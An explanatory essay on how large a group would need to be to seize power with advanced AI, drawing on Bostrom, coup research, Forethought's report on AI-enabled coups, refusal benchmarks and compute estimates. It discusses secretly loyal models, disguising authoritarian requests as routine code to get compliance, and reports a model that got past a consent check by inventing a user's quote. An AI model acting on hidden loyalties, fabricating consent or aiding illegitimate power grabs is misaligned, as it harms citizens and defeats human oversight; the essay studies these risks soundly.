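# How Large a Group Would Need to Be to Seize Power with AI, and Whether a Small One Could Do It Quickly

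## What "small" and "fast" mean in this question

An AI-enabled seizure of power is an attempt by a person, group or state to use advanced AI to take control of a country, the AI industry or the whole world. Writers on AI governance disagree about how many people and how much money and computing power it would take, and about whether a small actor could finish before anyone stopped it. Much of the discussion goes back to *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about what might follow once machines greatly exceed humans in nearly every kind of thinking. In a section of the fifth chapter headed "How large will the successful project be?", Bostrom considers a project that builds such a machine and gets far ahead of its competitors. He measures the project's size by "how many people's desires would be controlling its design", not by its buildings or budget.

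The number matters because those people might end up deciding a great deal for everyone else. *Extreme power concentration*, an article from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, argues that if AI systems come to do most of the work in the economy, the government and the armed forces, the goals people build into those systems will shape most of what happens. A few people who chose the goals could make very harmful choices that nobody could overrule, and could use the same systems to stay in power. The article also lists a counterargument, that concentrated power might reduce some of the other risks from AI. Someone who accepts that argument may prefer a small group in charge, but still has reason to ask who would be in it.

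Bostrom's count can also be zero. If an AI system escaped human control and pursued its own goals, no human desires would be in charge, and much of his book is about that danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, treat this danger separately from what they call human takeover, in which the danger comes from whoever controls the AI. Human takeover assumes that AI systems do what their controllers want.

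### The AI vocabulary

A current AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights. Developers train the model by running huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting the numbers until its output improves. Running the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. Training and inference both need compute, the computing power of specialised chips, which people in the field usually count in chips of some standard type.

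A developer pays a large cost to train a model before it is any use. Running the model costs little for one task, but the total grows with the number of copies. Suppose, for illustration, that one copy needs ten chips. A thief with the weights and ten chips could run one copy, while the developer, with a million chips, could run a hundred thousand. Stealing a model therefore doesn't give a group a large AI workforce, because the size of that workforce depends mostly on chips.

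A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available at the time. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in early 2025 that the compute used in notable frontier training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Each year, better methods also cut the compute needed to reach any fixed level of performance to roughly a third. Staying at the frontier therefore takes more and more compute, while matching an earlier frontier model takes less.

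Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights. Software is a non-rival good, meaning one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), concluded that openness may make it less likely that a small group monopolises the benefits of AI. He also thought that publishing code and scientific results could make the race closer around the time advanced AI arrives, and so tempt competitors to skimp on safety.

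Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a definition that is easier to test, under which a system must outperform at least 90 per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Automated AI research is the special case in which AI systems design and train better AI systems. It gets so much attention because the systems it produces can do further research. The developer that automates first might therefore improve faster, then use the improvement to speed up again.

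### Three measures of size

Bostrom illustrates his question with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. He writes that it employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers or building operators. The scientists and engineers who designed the bomb answered to the army, which answered to the government, which ultimately answered to the voters. Describing the size of such a project accurately takes at least three numbers.

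The controlling group is the people whose decisions the organisation and its AI systems carry out, however many others work there. Bostrom asks about the size of this group. The needed supporters are the people outside the group whose cooperation it needs. Resources commanded are the capital, compute and staff that the controlling group can direct. Staff and needed supporters overlap, but a manager can replace one welder with another, while a sole supplier or a finance ministry may have no substitute.

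Resources are well documented. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, the historian of nuclear secrecy Alex Wellerstein (2013) used a once-secret personnel report to find that the project had 125,310 contractor employees at its peak in June 1944, close to Bostrom's round number. Many more people worked on the project over time. The report shows about 610,000 hires up to the end of 1946, and Wellerstein estimates about 485,000 by the end of the war. Both figures may count workers twice if they left and were rehired.

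The usual cost figure needs a small correction. The Department of Energy's *The Manhattan Project* (2010) puts the project's spending at about $2.2 billion by the end of the war. A month-by-month table from an older official history, which a reader posted under Wellerstein's article, shows about $1.75 billion spent through August 1945 and reaches $2.2 billion only in December 1946.

Very few people controlled the Manhattan Project. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), the government's account of the work, names five men who controlled all phases of the project from September 1942: Vannevar Bush, James Conant, General Styer, Admiral Purnell and General Groves. A Top Policy Group set broad policy, and the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* says it also had five members. Bush and Conant belonged to both groups. Counting President Roosevelt, who approved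 the main plans, that makes nine people, or one for every 14,000 workers at the project's peak.

Bostrom extends the chain to the American electorate, then about a tenth of the world's adults. This seems too generous for the years when the bomb was being built. The Department of Energy notes that secrecy let the project's leaders make decisions with little regard for normal peacetime politics, and that many of the project's workers learned what they had been making from radio reports about Hiroshima. Even Harry Truman, who had known as a senator that the project existed, learned the full details only when he became president. Voters could hold the government to account only after the bomb existed.

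The needed supporters are harder to count, but most individual workers were not among them. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, a fifth of the construction workers left in an average month, and recruiters replaced them. The project depended far more on a few institutions. Groves had to persuade the Tennessee Eastman Corporation to operate one of the uranium plants, and when copper ran short, the Treasury lent almost 15,000 tons of silver for the magnets.

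80,000 Hours makes the common argument that large undertakings have so far required large human teams, and that the organisers had to convince those teams that the work was good or at least acceptable. An AI workforce would remove that need. The Manhattan Project fits this premise poorly, because most of the team never had the chance to judge the purpose of the work. It did take place during a popular war, and an order to build a factory arouses less suspicion than an order to arrest a parliament. Still, a large staff restrains its leaders only if its members know enough to object and are hard enough to replace.

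Resources also change in value. In 2014, in an online reading group on Bostrom's book, the researcher Paul Christiano imagined a company whose share of the world's resources rises from 0.01 per cent to 90 per cent after a drastic change in what is valuable, for instance if the capacity to do AI research suddenly became worth more than almost everything else. He thought this not too likely, but the possibility is a reason to state a group's size at a particular date.

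### Three prizes

How large a group must be depends on its goal. In increasing order of scale, the group might seek control of one state, a monopoly on frontier AI, or dominance over the world. Controlling a state means displacing its lawful government or leaving it in office without real power. Holding a monopoly on frontier AI means staying ahead of every other developer in every country. These goals are not successive steps, since a general who takes over a country without an AI industry gains no monopoly, and a company could hold the monopoly without governing anyone. 80,000 Hours notes that no single institution makes all the important decisions today, no country earns more than a quarter of world output, and no company earns as much as one per cent, so the path from capturing one institution to controlling everything may be long.

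The standard term for world dominance is Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", which a project has if its lead in technology and other respects is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Bostrom distinguishes having this advantage from using it. If the project uses it to suppress competitors, the result may be what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a tyranny, a democracy or an AI system, so the term doesn't specify how many people are in charge.

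The years after 1945 show how a monopoly can fall short of dominance. The United States was the only nuclear power until the Soviet test of 1949, and Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage in that period and for some time afterwards. It did not use that advantage to disarm the Soviet Union. In *Superintelligence 7*, the reading group's discussion of the chapter, Katja Grace (2014) added that although the country might have dominated the world this way, any small group inside the project would have found it hard to do so. Another participant doubted that even the country could have managed it, since the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Grace's point holds either way, because the nine men at the top of the project controlled the bomb only as officers of a state whose cooperation they needed.

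Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a tighter definition. An actor has the advantage if it could, acting alone, stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues to develop, and if it could plausibly bring itself to do so. This is looser than Bostrom's definition in one respect, because the holder need not rule anybody. Pimpale reasons that an actor who holds its rivals back and keeps developing will eventually dominate them. The definition is stricter in another respect, because a weapon that its owner would never use no longer counts. By this definition, the United States of the late 1940s probably had no decisive strategic advantage, and the same technology could give one to a terrorist group but not to an elected government.

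### Who might try

A clique is a handful of people inside a government or company who use the institution's resources for their own ends. They might be a head of state and a few aides, some executives, or engineers with access to the training process. A clique has the smallest controlling group and may command enormous resources, but only while its colleagues don't notice or choose not to interfere.

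A company acting as a whole does not have to hide from its own management. It is controlled by its executives, its board and whoever can outvote them, but it needs the support of chip suppliers, customers, staff and the government of the country where its data centres are, among others. A state already has an army and the power to tax. The group that controls it can range from a dictator and a small circle to something like an electorate, so a state winning an AI race may or may not count as a small group winning. These kinds of group can also mix, as when officials and executives act together.

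The smallest possible group is a lone outsider. In 2014 Bostrom did not rule out a single hacker, because he thought the last breakthrough might be a simple idea that one person could find. Pimpale notes that Bostrom and others formed these ideas before today's large language models, when some theorists expected advanced AI to come from explicit programming. A lone inventor is unlikely to build a model that needs long and expensive training. One person could more plausibly steal a finished model or download an open-weight one, but would still need chips to run it.

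### How fast is fast

Bostrom classifies takeoffs, the passage from human-level to vastly superhuman AI, by how long they last. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or longer. He draws the lines there because of what people could do in the time available. In a fast takeoff, everything depends on preparations already in place. A moderate one gives governments time to use existing institutions, and a slow one gives them time to build new ones. Usage has since drifted, and Pimpale calls a takeoff of months to years slow.

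An attempt to seize power is best described as fast if it succeeds before the people who could stop it have noticed it, decided what to do and done it. Who those people are depends on what is being seized. For a coup, they are the country's own soldiers, courts and citizens, who may have days to respond. For a monopoly on frontier AI, they are rival developers and regulators, and the attempt is fast if the leader can make its position permanent before its lead runs out. For world dominance, they are other states, including some with nuclear weapons.

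Reaction times are often long, and AI will not shorten all of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the American drug regulator must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. Even in the Covid-19 emergency, it held a key meeting on the first vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. They also cite Robert Kennedy's judgement that if a decision had been forced within twenty-four hours during the Cuban missile crisis, it would have been different and much riskier. They suggest that if technology speeds up tenfold while people and institutions do not, the effect is like living through the last century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

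Concealment also gives a group more time, because people can't react to what they haven't seen. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with an invented company whose AI begins to do research as well as human scientists in 2029. Its executives gain effective control of the country only in 2035, and six years is slow by Bostrom's calendar. But news, official briefings and personal AI advisers all pass through systems that the executives influence, so most people see nothing to resist. The Manhattan Project kept its purpose from the American public for about three years, but Soviet spies were passing its secrets to Moscow, and the Soviet bomb followed the American one by about 49 months.

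The candidates also differ in how long they can keep control of the AI. Pimpale asks whether a rogue employee who controlled a superintelligent system for a few hours could gain a decisive advantage, and whether the leaders of a coup could do it in a few days. Someone with only a few hours of access must either seize power in that time or use it to get longer access. A government in office can spread the same work over years.

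## How many people a seizure of power needs

No ruler has ever governed a country alone. Orders take effect only when soldiers, police officers, tax collectors and clerks carry them out, and any of these people can refuse, stall or change sides. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, presents a theory of how many people a ruler has to keep happy. The selectorate is everyone with some say in who rules and some prospect of sharing in the rewards. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in office. In a democracy it is a large share of the voters, while in a military dictatorship it may be a few dozen officers.

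A ruler can reward the coalition with private goods, such as money and jobs, or with public goods, such as roads and peace, which benefit everybody. Which works better depends on the coalition's size. If a ruler has $1 billion a year to spend, 1,000 supporters could get $1 million each, but 5 million would get only $200 each, and a new hospital would probably win more of them over. Size also affects loyalty. People who help a challenger into power can't be sure of a place in the new coalition, and in the simplest version of the model their chance is the coalition's size divided by the selectorate's. If the 1,000 supporters come from a selectorate of a million, a defector gives up a guaranteed $1 million a year for a one-in-a-thousand chance of the same sum. If the coalition is half the selectorate, the chance is one in two, so a defector loses much less on average.

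Rulers therefore do best with a small coalition whose members they can replace from a large pool. Obedient AI systems would be the extreme case, since the pool would never run out and they would need no share of the money.

The theory puts most conscripts and clerks outside the coalition because a ruler can replace any one of them, but they still matter when they refuse to cooperate as a group. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, as chancellor. The army's commanders declined to fight the rebels, and the elected government fled. But senior civil servants would not work for Kapp, the trade unions called a general strike, and he gave up after four days.

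### Coups and the people who stand aside

A coup is the fastest ordinary way to take a state. Singh's *Seizing Power* covers 471 military coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, about half of which failed. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research non-profit Forethought, counts over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. According to the report, some succeeded with just a few battalions, which means perhaps two or three thousand soldiers in countries whose armies were many times larger.

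The small numbers make sense if a coup is mostly a contest over what other officers expect. Naunihal Singh spent 300 hours interviewing coup participants. According to a review in War on the Rocks, most told him that their own politics had little to do with which side they took. They chose the side more likely to win, for their own sake and their soldiers'. Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each person mainly wants to make the same choice as the others. Singh rejects the idea that a coup works like a battle, which the stronger force wins, or like an election among soldiers.

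An invented example shows why politics has so little effect on whether an officer joins a coup. Suppose an officer gets 10 points for being on the winning side if it is the side the officer prefers, 7 points if it is the other side, and minus 100 for being on the losing side, which can mean prison or death. An officer who prefers the government should still join the coup if its chance of success looks higher than 50.7 per cent, and one who prefers the coup should join above 49.3 per cent. Political preference therefore moves the threshold by less than two percentage points, while a rumour about what the next regiment is doing could easily move the officer's estimate of the coup's chances by twenty.

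Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won, which Singh calls "making a fact". A review in Australian Outlook notes that plotters of higher rank succeed more often, and Singh's account explains this, since a general can claim victory more credibly than a sergeant. His account also helps explain why old democracies are safe from coups. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, a theoretical article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, argues that officers who have seen a regime survive earlier attempts may hold back however dissatisfied they become, because each expects the others to hold back.

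The success rate of about one half is a weaker guide to the difficulty of coups than it seems. Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging, so the rate measures how much risk plotters will accept. In this model, extra numbers add nothing to a plot, and its strength comes from arms, command and proximity. If Capozza is right, a technology that made coups easier would lead to more attempts, but roughly the same share would succeed, so the success rate alone would not reveal the change.

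A coup's controlling group can be a handful of people, but it needs two kinds of supporters. A few thousand have to carry out the coup. The others have to go along with it, which means that the rest of the armed forces stand aside and that officials and workers go back to their jobs afterwards.

### The argument that AI removes the need

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think that advanced AI could let a very small group, or one person, do without both kinds. Their argument has four steps:

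1. AI systems will be able to do the work of soldiers, officials and researchers, better and more cheaply than people.
2. Armies, governments and AI companies will put these systems in the place of people.
3. Somebody will be able to make the systems loyal to one person, either openly or in secret.
4. That person will then need few human supporters, or none.

A loyal system here is one that puts a particular person's orders above the law and above everyone else's orders. The report's three risk factors are open loyalty to the head of an institution, secret loyalty, and exclusive access to the most capable systems. Exclusive access depends on how far one AI project can pull ahead of the rest.

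The report derives several routes through the state from these factors. An army might buy autonomous weapons whose command structure gives too much weight to one person's orders, or weapons that are secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command. A group with far better hacking ability than anyone else might take over weapons that were sound when the army bought them. Somebody might also build a private force, a route that mainly concerns companies. The slowest route needs no robots. A head of state already has many legal powers that go unused for lack of staff, and cheap AI labour would allow far more surveillance and selective prosecution. Using AI to replace the staff of bodies that check the executive, such as an electoral commission, would remove people who could have refused or spoken out.

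Forethought also points out that governments funded by oil revenue are often less accountable to their citizens than governments funded by taxes. If a few AI companies came to pay most of a country's taxes, its rulers would similarly have less reason to care whether anyone else prospered, which closely fits Bueno de Mesquita's theory.

### How far each step holds

Forethought forecasts that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain. It also cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. Robots would still need major technical progress to match people at every task. AI is closer to matching people at desk work, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for two models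 released that September that both remained well below its human researchers and engineers in AI research.

So AI will probably be able to replace officials and analysts before it can replace soldiers. A plotter in the next few years would still need human battalions, and human commanders elsewhere willing to stand aside. But a sitting government that wanted to hollow out its own courts and agencies might be able to buy AI to do much of the work.

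Forethought expects armies to be cautious about handing the fighting over to machines, but thinks that competition between states would erode this caution and that a war scare could rush the decision. If a few battalions are enough for a coup, only a small part of the force would have to be automated. But in past coups, a few battalions won because other units thought resistance was hopeless. When human soldiers join a coup, that is some evidence that support is spreading. A column of machines is evidence only that someone controls them, so a commander across the city might not conclude that resistance is hopeless. On the other hand, opponents could not persuade the machines to give up. Nobody knows how these effects balance, and I would not use the historical number of battalions to estimate how many robots a coup needs.

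Early in 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the US government use the company's models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. According to *The Dictatorship Eval*, by the political scientist Andrew Hall, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called this an attempt to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The dispute shows that a state that automates with a private company's models comes to need that company's support, and may not tolerate this for long.

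In discussing open loyalty, Forethought expects pressure to make AI systems follow the law rather than obey leaders blindly, but it describes how that pressure could fail. In one of its hypothetical cases, an army trains its robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. This would be hard to settle even with good intentions, because in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what the law is.

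An AI system with a secret loyalty would appear to serve the institution that uses it while favouring somebody else, as a human spy does. Forethought thinks nobody could easily build such a loyalty into a prominent model today, because the work would take many skilled people and one of them would probably notice or talk. Those people would become unnecessary only once AI systems did most of the engineering at the company developing the model. Outside auditors might still find the loyalty, and methods for finding hidden objectives are improving, but auditors can fail if the company gives them too little access or has much better AI than they do.

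### The people who remain

Before full automation, a plotter still needs some people he can't replace, and they differ mostly in how quickly their refusal takes effect. Officers can stop a coup within hours by keeping their troops in barracks or sending them to defend the parliament. So can the security teams that control access to the AI systems, if they notice what is happening and have the authority to act. Forethought considers senior executives the most serious threat to an AI company's security, so a security team that answers only to them is a weak check on them.

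A strike by the staff of data centres and power stations would take days or weeks to have an effect. Backup generators can keep a data centre running through a short strike, so a plotter who wins in two days may not be affected. A regime that has to govern for months would be badly hurt, much as Kapp was by the general strike. Robots could eventually take over these jobs, but maintaining a power grid involves awkward physical work in thousands of places.

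If the few firms that make advanced chips boycotted a group seizing power, the chips already installed would keep working for years. The boycott could limit how strong the resulting regime became, but it could hardly prevent the seizure itself. So counting chip makers among the people a coup needs would make a fast coup look harder than it is.

### Whether the AI would refuse

AI systems might also refuse to help. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's constitution*, which describes how its general-access models should behave and which it uses in training them. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a *California Law Review* essay, finds one passage especially striking. The passage compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, and says Claude should likewise refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic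 itself". The constitution's reason is a concern Forethought shares, that AI could replace people who could have refused. To judge legitimacy, it directs Claude to consider whether somebody is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, says the company's models should not erode civic participation. That principle applies more clearly to a rigged election than to troops occupying a ministry, which other rules, such as those against helping with violence, would have to cover.

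In March 2026 Hall tested five leading models on 138 scenarios, with requests for help with tasks such as mass surveillance, disinformation and rigging an AI model to hide safety problems from inspectors. Other AI models graded each answer from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as resistance. Claude and ChatGPT resisted every direct request, while Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80 per cent. When Hall disguised the requests as small software changes, in code that was plainly part of an authoritarian project, all five models complied almost every time. One fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for.

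This is the worrying result for a half-automated government, where most of the work would look like the software task. Few officials are ever ordered to end democracy, because the work reaches them as ordinary files to process.

Newer models seem to do better. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* copied the test's public leaderboard in July 2026, by which time Hall's project was using 103 private scenarios. Claude Fable 5 resisted 91 per cent of them, GPT-5.6 Sol 85 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 53 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 12 per cent. These figures are second-hand, but the spread is too wide for a copying error to explain. The spread is itself a problem, because a plotter who can choose among models needs only one capable model that complies.

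Martorell and colleagues tested more everyday requests. They wrote 576 messages in which a user wants to gain power, reduce someone else's, or take it from someone, added 192 control requests that shift no power, and sent them to 24 American and Chinese models. The models refused 23.6 per cent of the power-seeking requests, and the rate rose from 13.8 per cent when the loser would be one individual to 41.3 per cent when it would be a whole society. Even then, the models still gave some help more than half the time. The messages named no methods, and a model could satisfy many of them with harmless advice, so a low refusal rate here doesn't show that the models would help with a coup. When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of refusal about doubled, which might slow a power grab in which AI systems pass orders to each other.

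Claims of authority are a more likely weak point, since the people best placed to seize a state already hold high office. Anthropic's system card reports an audit of about 4,100 simulated sessions per model, in which another AI system tried to draw out bad behaviour. One of the scores covered help with undermining democracy, including planning coups. Claude Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse slightly more overall than Claude Opus 5 did, and it more readily accepted claims of authorisation it could not check.

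Whoever deploys a model can also change how it behaves. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian attitudes, tested 17 models with a simple authoritarian system prompt, meaning standing instructions from the operator. Only two remained stable in the attitudes they expressed, which may differ from what they would do. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* and found that the models that refused most often were not the hardest to get around, so a high refusal rate is weak evidence that a model would resist a determined user.

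After a successful coup, AI models' refusals could also help the usurper by hindering resistance. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that models routinely decline to help people get around rules, even rules made by an illegitimate authority.

All these tests concern the versions of models that ordinary users get. Anthropic's system card mentions a "helpful-only" version that exists during training and has no safeguards, so the people who control it face no refusals. In his newsletter, Free Systems, Hall welcomes Anthropic's use of his test in training its models but warns that the head of an AI company, or a powerful official, will always be able to get around a model's guardrails. Refusals are therefore useful against a colonel with an ordinary subscription, but the check on a company's own leaders is still its staff.

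### One power grab, counted twice

In an invented country, a president loses an election and orders the state to keep him in office. He needs 2,000 soldiers to hold the capital and 6,000 officials to run the police, the prosecution service and the election authority. Either group stops functioning if it loses a third of its capacity. In a second version of the example, AI systems do half of the work in each group.

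| | Human staff | Half-automated staff |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Soldiers who must refuse to stop him | 667 (33%) | 667 (67%) |
| Officials | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Officials who must refuse to stop him | 2,000 (33%) | 2,000 (67%) |
| Result if 40% of each group refuse | He fails | He stays |
| People who run and guard the AI systems | 0 | 150 |

If AI does a share *a* of the work and the body fails when it loses a share *f* of its work, then at least *f* / (1 − *a*) of the remaining staff must refuse to work for it to fail. If *f* is one third, automating half the work raises the share who must refuse from one third to two thirds. In that case, once AI does more than two thirds of the work, the remaining staff can't stop the president even if they all refuse.

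Two thirds is also much harder to reach than one third because, as Singh argues, each soldier who thinks of refusing has to believe that enough others will. A court ruling or a large demonstration helps by giving them all the same signal at the same time. In the automated version there are just as many judges and demonstrators, but they have fewer people to influence.

Automation also creates a new group that could stop the president. If a shift of twenty people can switch the AI systems off, the smallest number able to end the attempt falls from 667 to 20. Twenty people who know each other can agree to refuse far more easily than 667 soldiers in separate units. But the president can also choose, watch and pay them. A bribe of $100 million comes to $12,500 each for the 8,000 people in the human version and about $667,000 each for the 150 who run and guard the AI. Each member's reward grows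 as the winning coalition shrinks, as Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues would predict.

The AI's own refusal would count for more than any of these groups, if it held. Copies of one model tend to answer alike, so if the model refused, the president would lose half his capacity at once and fail even if no human objected. If the model were loyal to him, he could rely on that same half. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers. In the example, if two suppliers each did a quarter of the work, a hidden loyalty in one model would give a plotter only a quarter of the force. One model's refusal would no longer be enough to stop him, but only 17 per cent of soldiers would also have to refuse.

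Forethought also proposes that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup, and that major orders should need the approval of several senior officials, possibly with a judicial veto. Anyone trying to seize power would then again need the support of each person with a veto. Such a rule works only if the AI systems wait for real approval. In one of the rare cases that Anthropic's internal monitoring caught in 2026, a check required the user's consent before a deletion, and a model got past it by making up a quote in which the user consented.

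## How much money and compute it takes

A group that wants AI systems to replace soldiers and officials needs a capable model and enough chips to run many copies of it. The group may already run an organisation that has both. Otherwise, it can build or rent them, or steal the model. Building costs the most, and the largest data centres have grown about fifteenfold in little more than two years.

### The price of a place at the frontier

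Most counts of compute use H100 equivalents. The H100, a chip Nvidia began selling in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ (a thousand trillion) arithmetic operations a second. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the size of data centres from satellite images and building permits, lists Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest, with about 1.5 million H100 equivalents. Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Its computers can draw 1,246 megawatts, not counting cooling. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about four in five of these power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

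Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Epoch AI's earlier *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. At either price, Colossus 2 would have cost around $50 billion.

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast that the largest training cluster of 2026 would have about a million H100 equivalents, draw a gigawatt and cost tens of billions of dollars. Colossus 2 is a little larger than that. He expected 10 million H100 equivalents in 2028 and 100 million in 2030, when the cluster would cost more than a trillion dollars. Epoch AI calculates that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that pace would just about keep up with his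 forecast. Announced plans would fall short of it. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest that Epoch tracks, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. At Colossus 2's ratio of chips to power, that is enough for about 2.7 million H100 equivalents, though better chips would raise the number.

Labs rarely publish the cost of a training run, but the price of a data centre gives a rough figure. Spreading the $38 billion over five years and adding the operating cost gives $8.5 billion a year for a one-gigawatt site. A run that occupied the whole site for 100 days would cost about $2.3 billion, before interest and the owner's profit. Real runs may well cost less, because one site can run several jobs at once. In 2024 Ben Cottier and colleagues forecast that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and a 100-day run on less than half of a one-gigawatt site would already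 cost that much.

Anthropic published its accounts in a prospectus before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, about 14 times the figure a year earlier, and compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The operating loss was $693 million. The net loss was $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion came from a rise in the value of notes and similar instruments that investors can exchange for shares.

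Compute spending then rose to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, or close to $40 billion a year, Epoch AI estimates. In 2023 it was $433 million. The whole Manhattan Project cost roughly $40 billion in today's money. OpenAI is on a similar scale. It reportedly told investors in the autumn that its revenue had reached a rate of $50 billion a year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). It has also committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026).

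Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have only a few thousand staff each, judging by their revenue per employee. In May 2026 Epoch AI put that figure at about $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI, more than at any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000. Unlike the Manhattan Project's headcount, these staff counts leave out most of the people who make Anthropic's chips and data centres, because they work for other firms.

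A lab trying to seize power would need the support of a few very large suppliers. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic. Hindustan Times notes that they and Microsoft also sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts OpenAI's 2025 costs at $34 billion, with close to half going to Microsoft. It relies on accounts that became public through the journalist Ed Zitron. A lab's leaders would find it much harder to replace a supplier like Microsoft than an engineer who objected to their plans.

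### Running a model matters as much as training it

More chips let a group run more copies of a model and can also improve each copy's work. Recent models do better on hard problems when they generate more reasoning before they answer, so a lab can get better answers from the same weights by using more compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* counts such methods among the improvements labs make after the main training. Anthropic informally estimated that these improvements together gave another threefold gain in efficiency each year.

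In October 2025 OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100 equivalents and used some 44 per cent of them to run models, much of that for customers, according to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*. If a clique inside the company diverted the chips that serve customers, it would lose the income that paid for them, and the customers would notice within minutes. Chips used for training and experiments would be easier to divert quietly, since only staff would see the difference.

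The usual way to estimate an AI workforce is a division:

number of AI workers = available compute ÷ compute per worker at human speed

Hardware that can run a million copies of an AI at human speed can instead run roughly 100,000 at ten times that speed. Forethought calculates that one copy thinking ten times as fast as a person, around the clock, does 30 days of human thinking in a day. A group that has to act before its opponents can organise might prefer fewer, faster copies.

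### How many workers a lab could run

Forethought's report forecasts millions or billions of human-level AI copies in 2030, and a diagram in the report narrows this to between 1 and 10 billion. The number depends on how much computation a human brain does, which nobody knows. Forethought uses a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

The compute behind the forecast can be worked out from the footnotes, where Forethought estimates a workforce equivalent to 5 million to 50 billion people. An AI system can work all 8,760 hours of a year, almost five times the 1,800 hours of an average American worker, so that workforce would take about 1 million to 10 billion copies. A million copies running at 10¹⁷ operations a second each would need 10²³ operations a second in total, as would 10 billion copies at 10¹³ each. About 100 million H100s would supply that, the number Aschenbrenner forecast for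 the largest cluster in 2030.

The same division can be done for an existing lab. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives OpenAI about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, in an estimate from around the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If OpenAI kept pace, it now has about 4.4 million.

| Operations per second for one worker | OpenAI, end of 2025 (1.7 million H100s) | OpenAI now, if it kept pace (4.4 million) | Forethought's project in 2030 (100 million) |
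|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 170 million | 440 million | 10 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | 1.7 million | 4.4 million | 100 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 17,000 | 44,000 | 1 million |

Hardware accounts for a factor of about 23 between OpenAI's present fleet and the 2030 project. With growth of 2.6-fold a year, OpenAI would close that gap in 2030, so this part of the forecast is roughly on trend. The rest of the difference comes from the estimate of the brain's computing speed. Getting the 1 to 10 billion copies in Forethought's diagram requires assuming 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations a second, the low end of Forethought's range. Epoch AI uses 10¹⁵, and at that figure the 2030 project would run 100 million copies.

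The table also assumes that every chip runs AI workers at full capacity. Epoch counted only the chips that OpenAI used for running models, and assumed that these delivered between 5 and 30 per cent of their maximum output. With the brain method, this gave an estimate of about 100,000 workers in October 2025.

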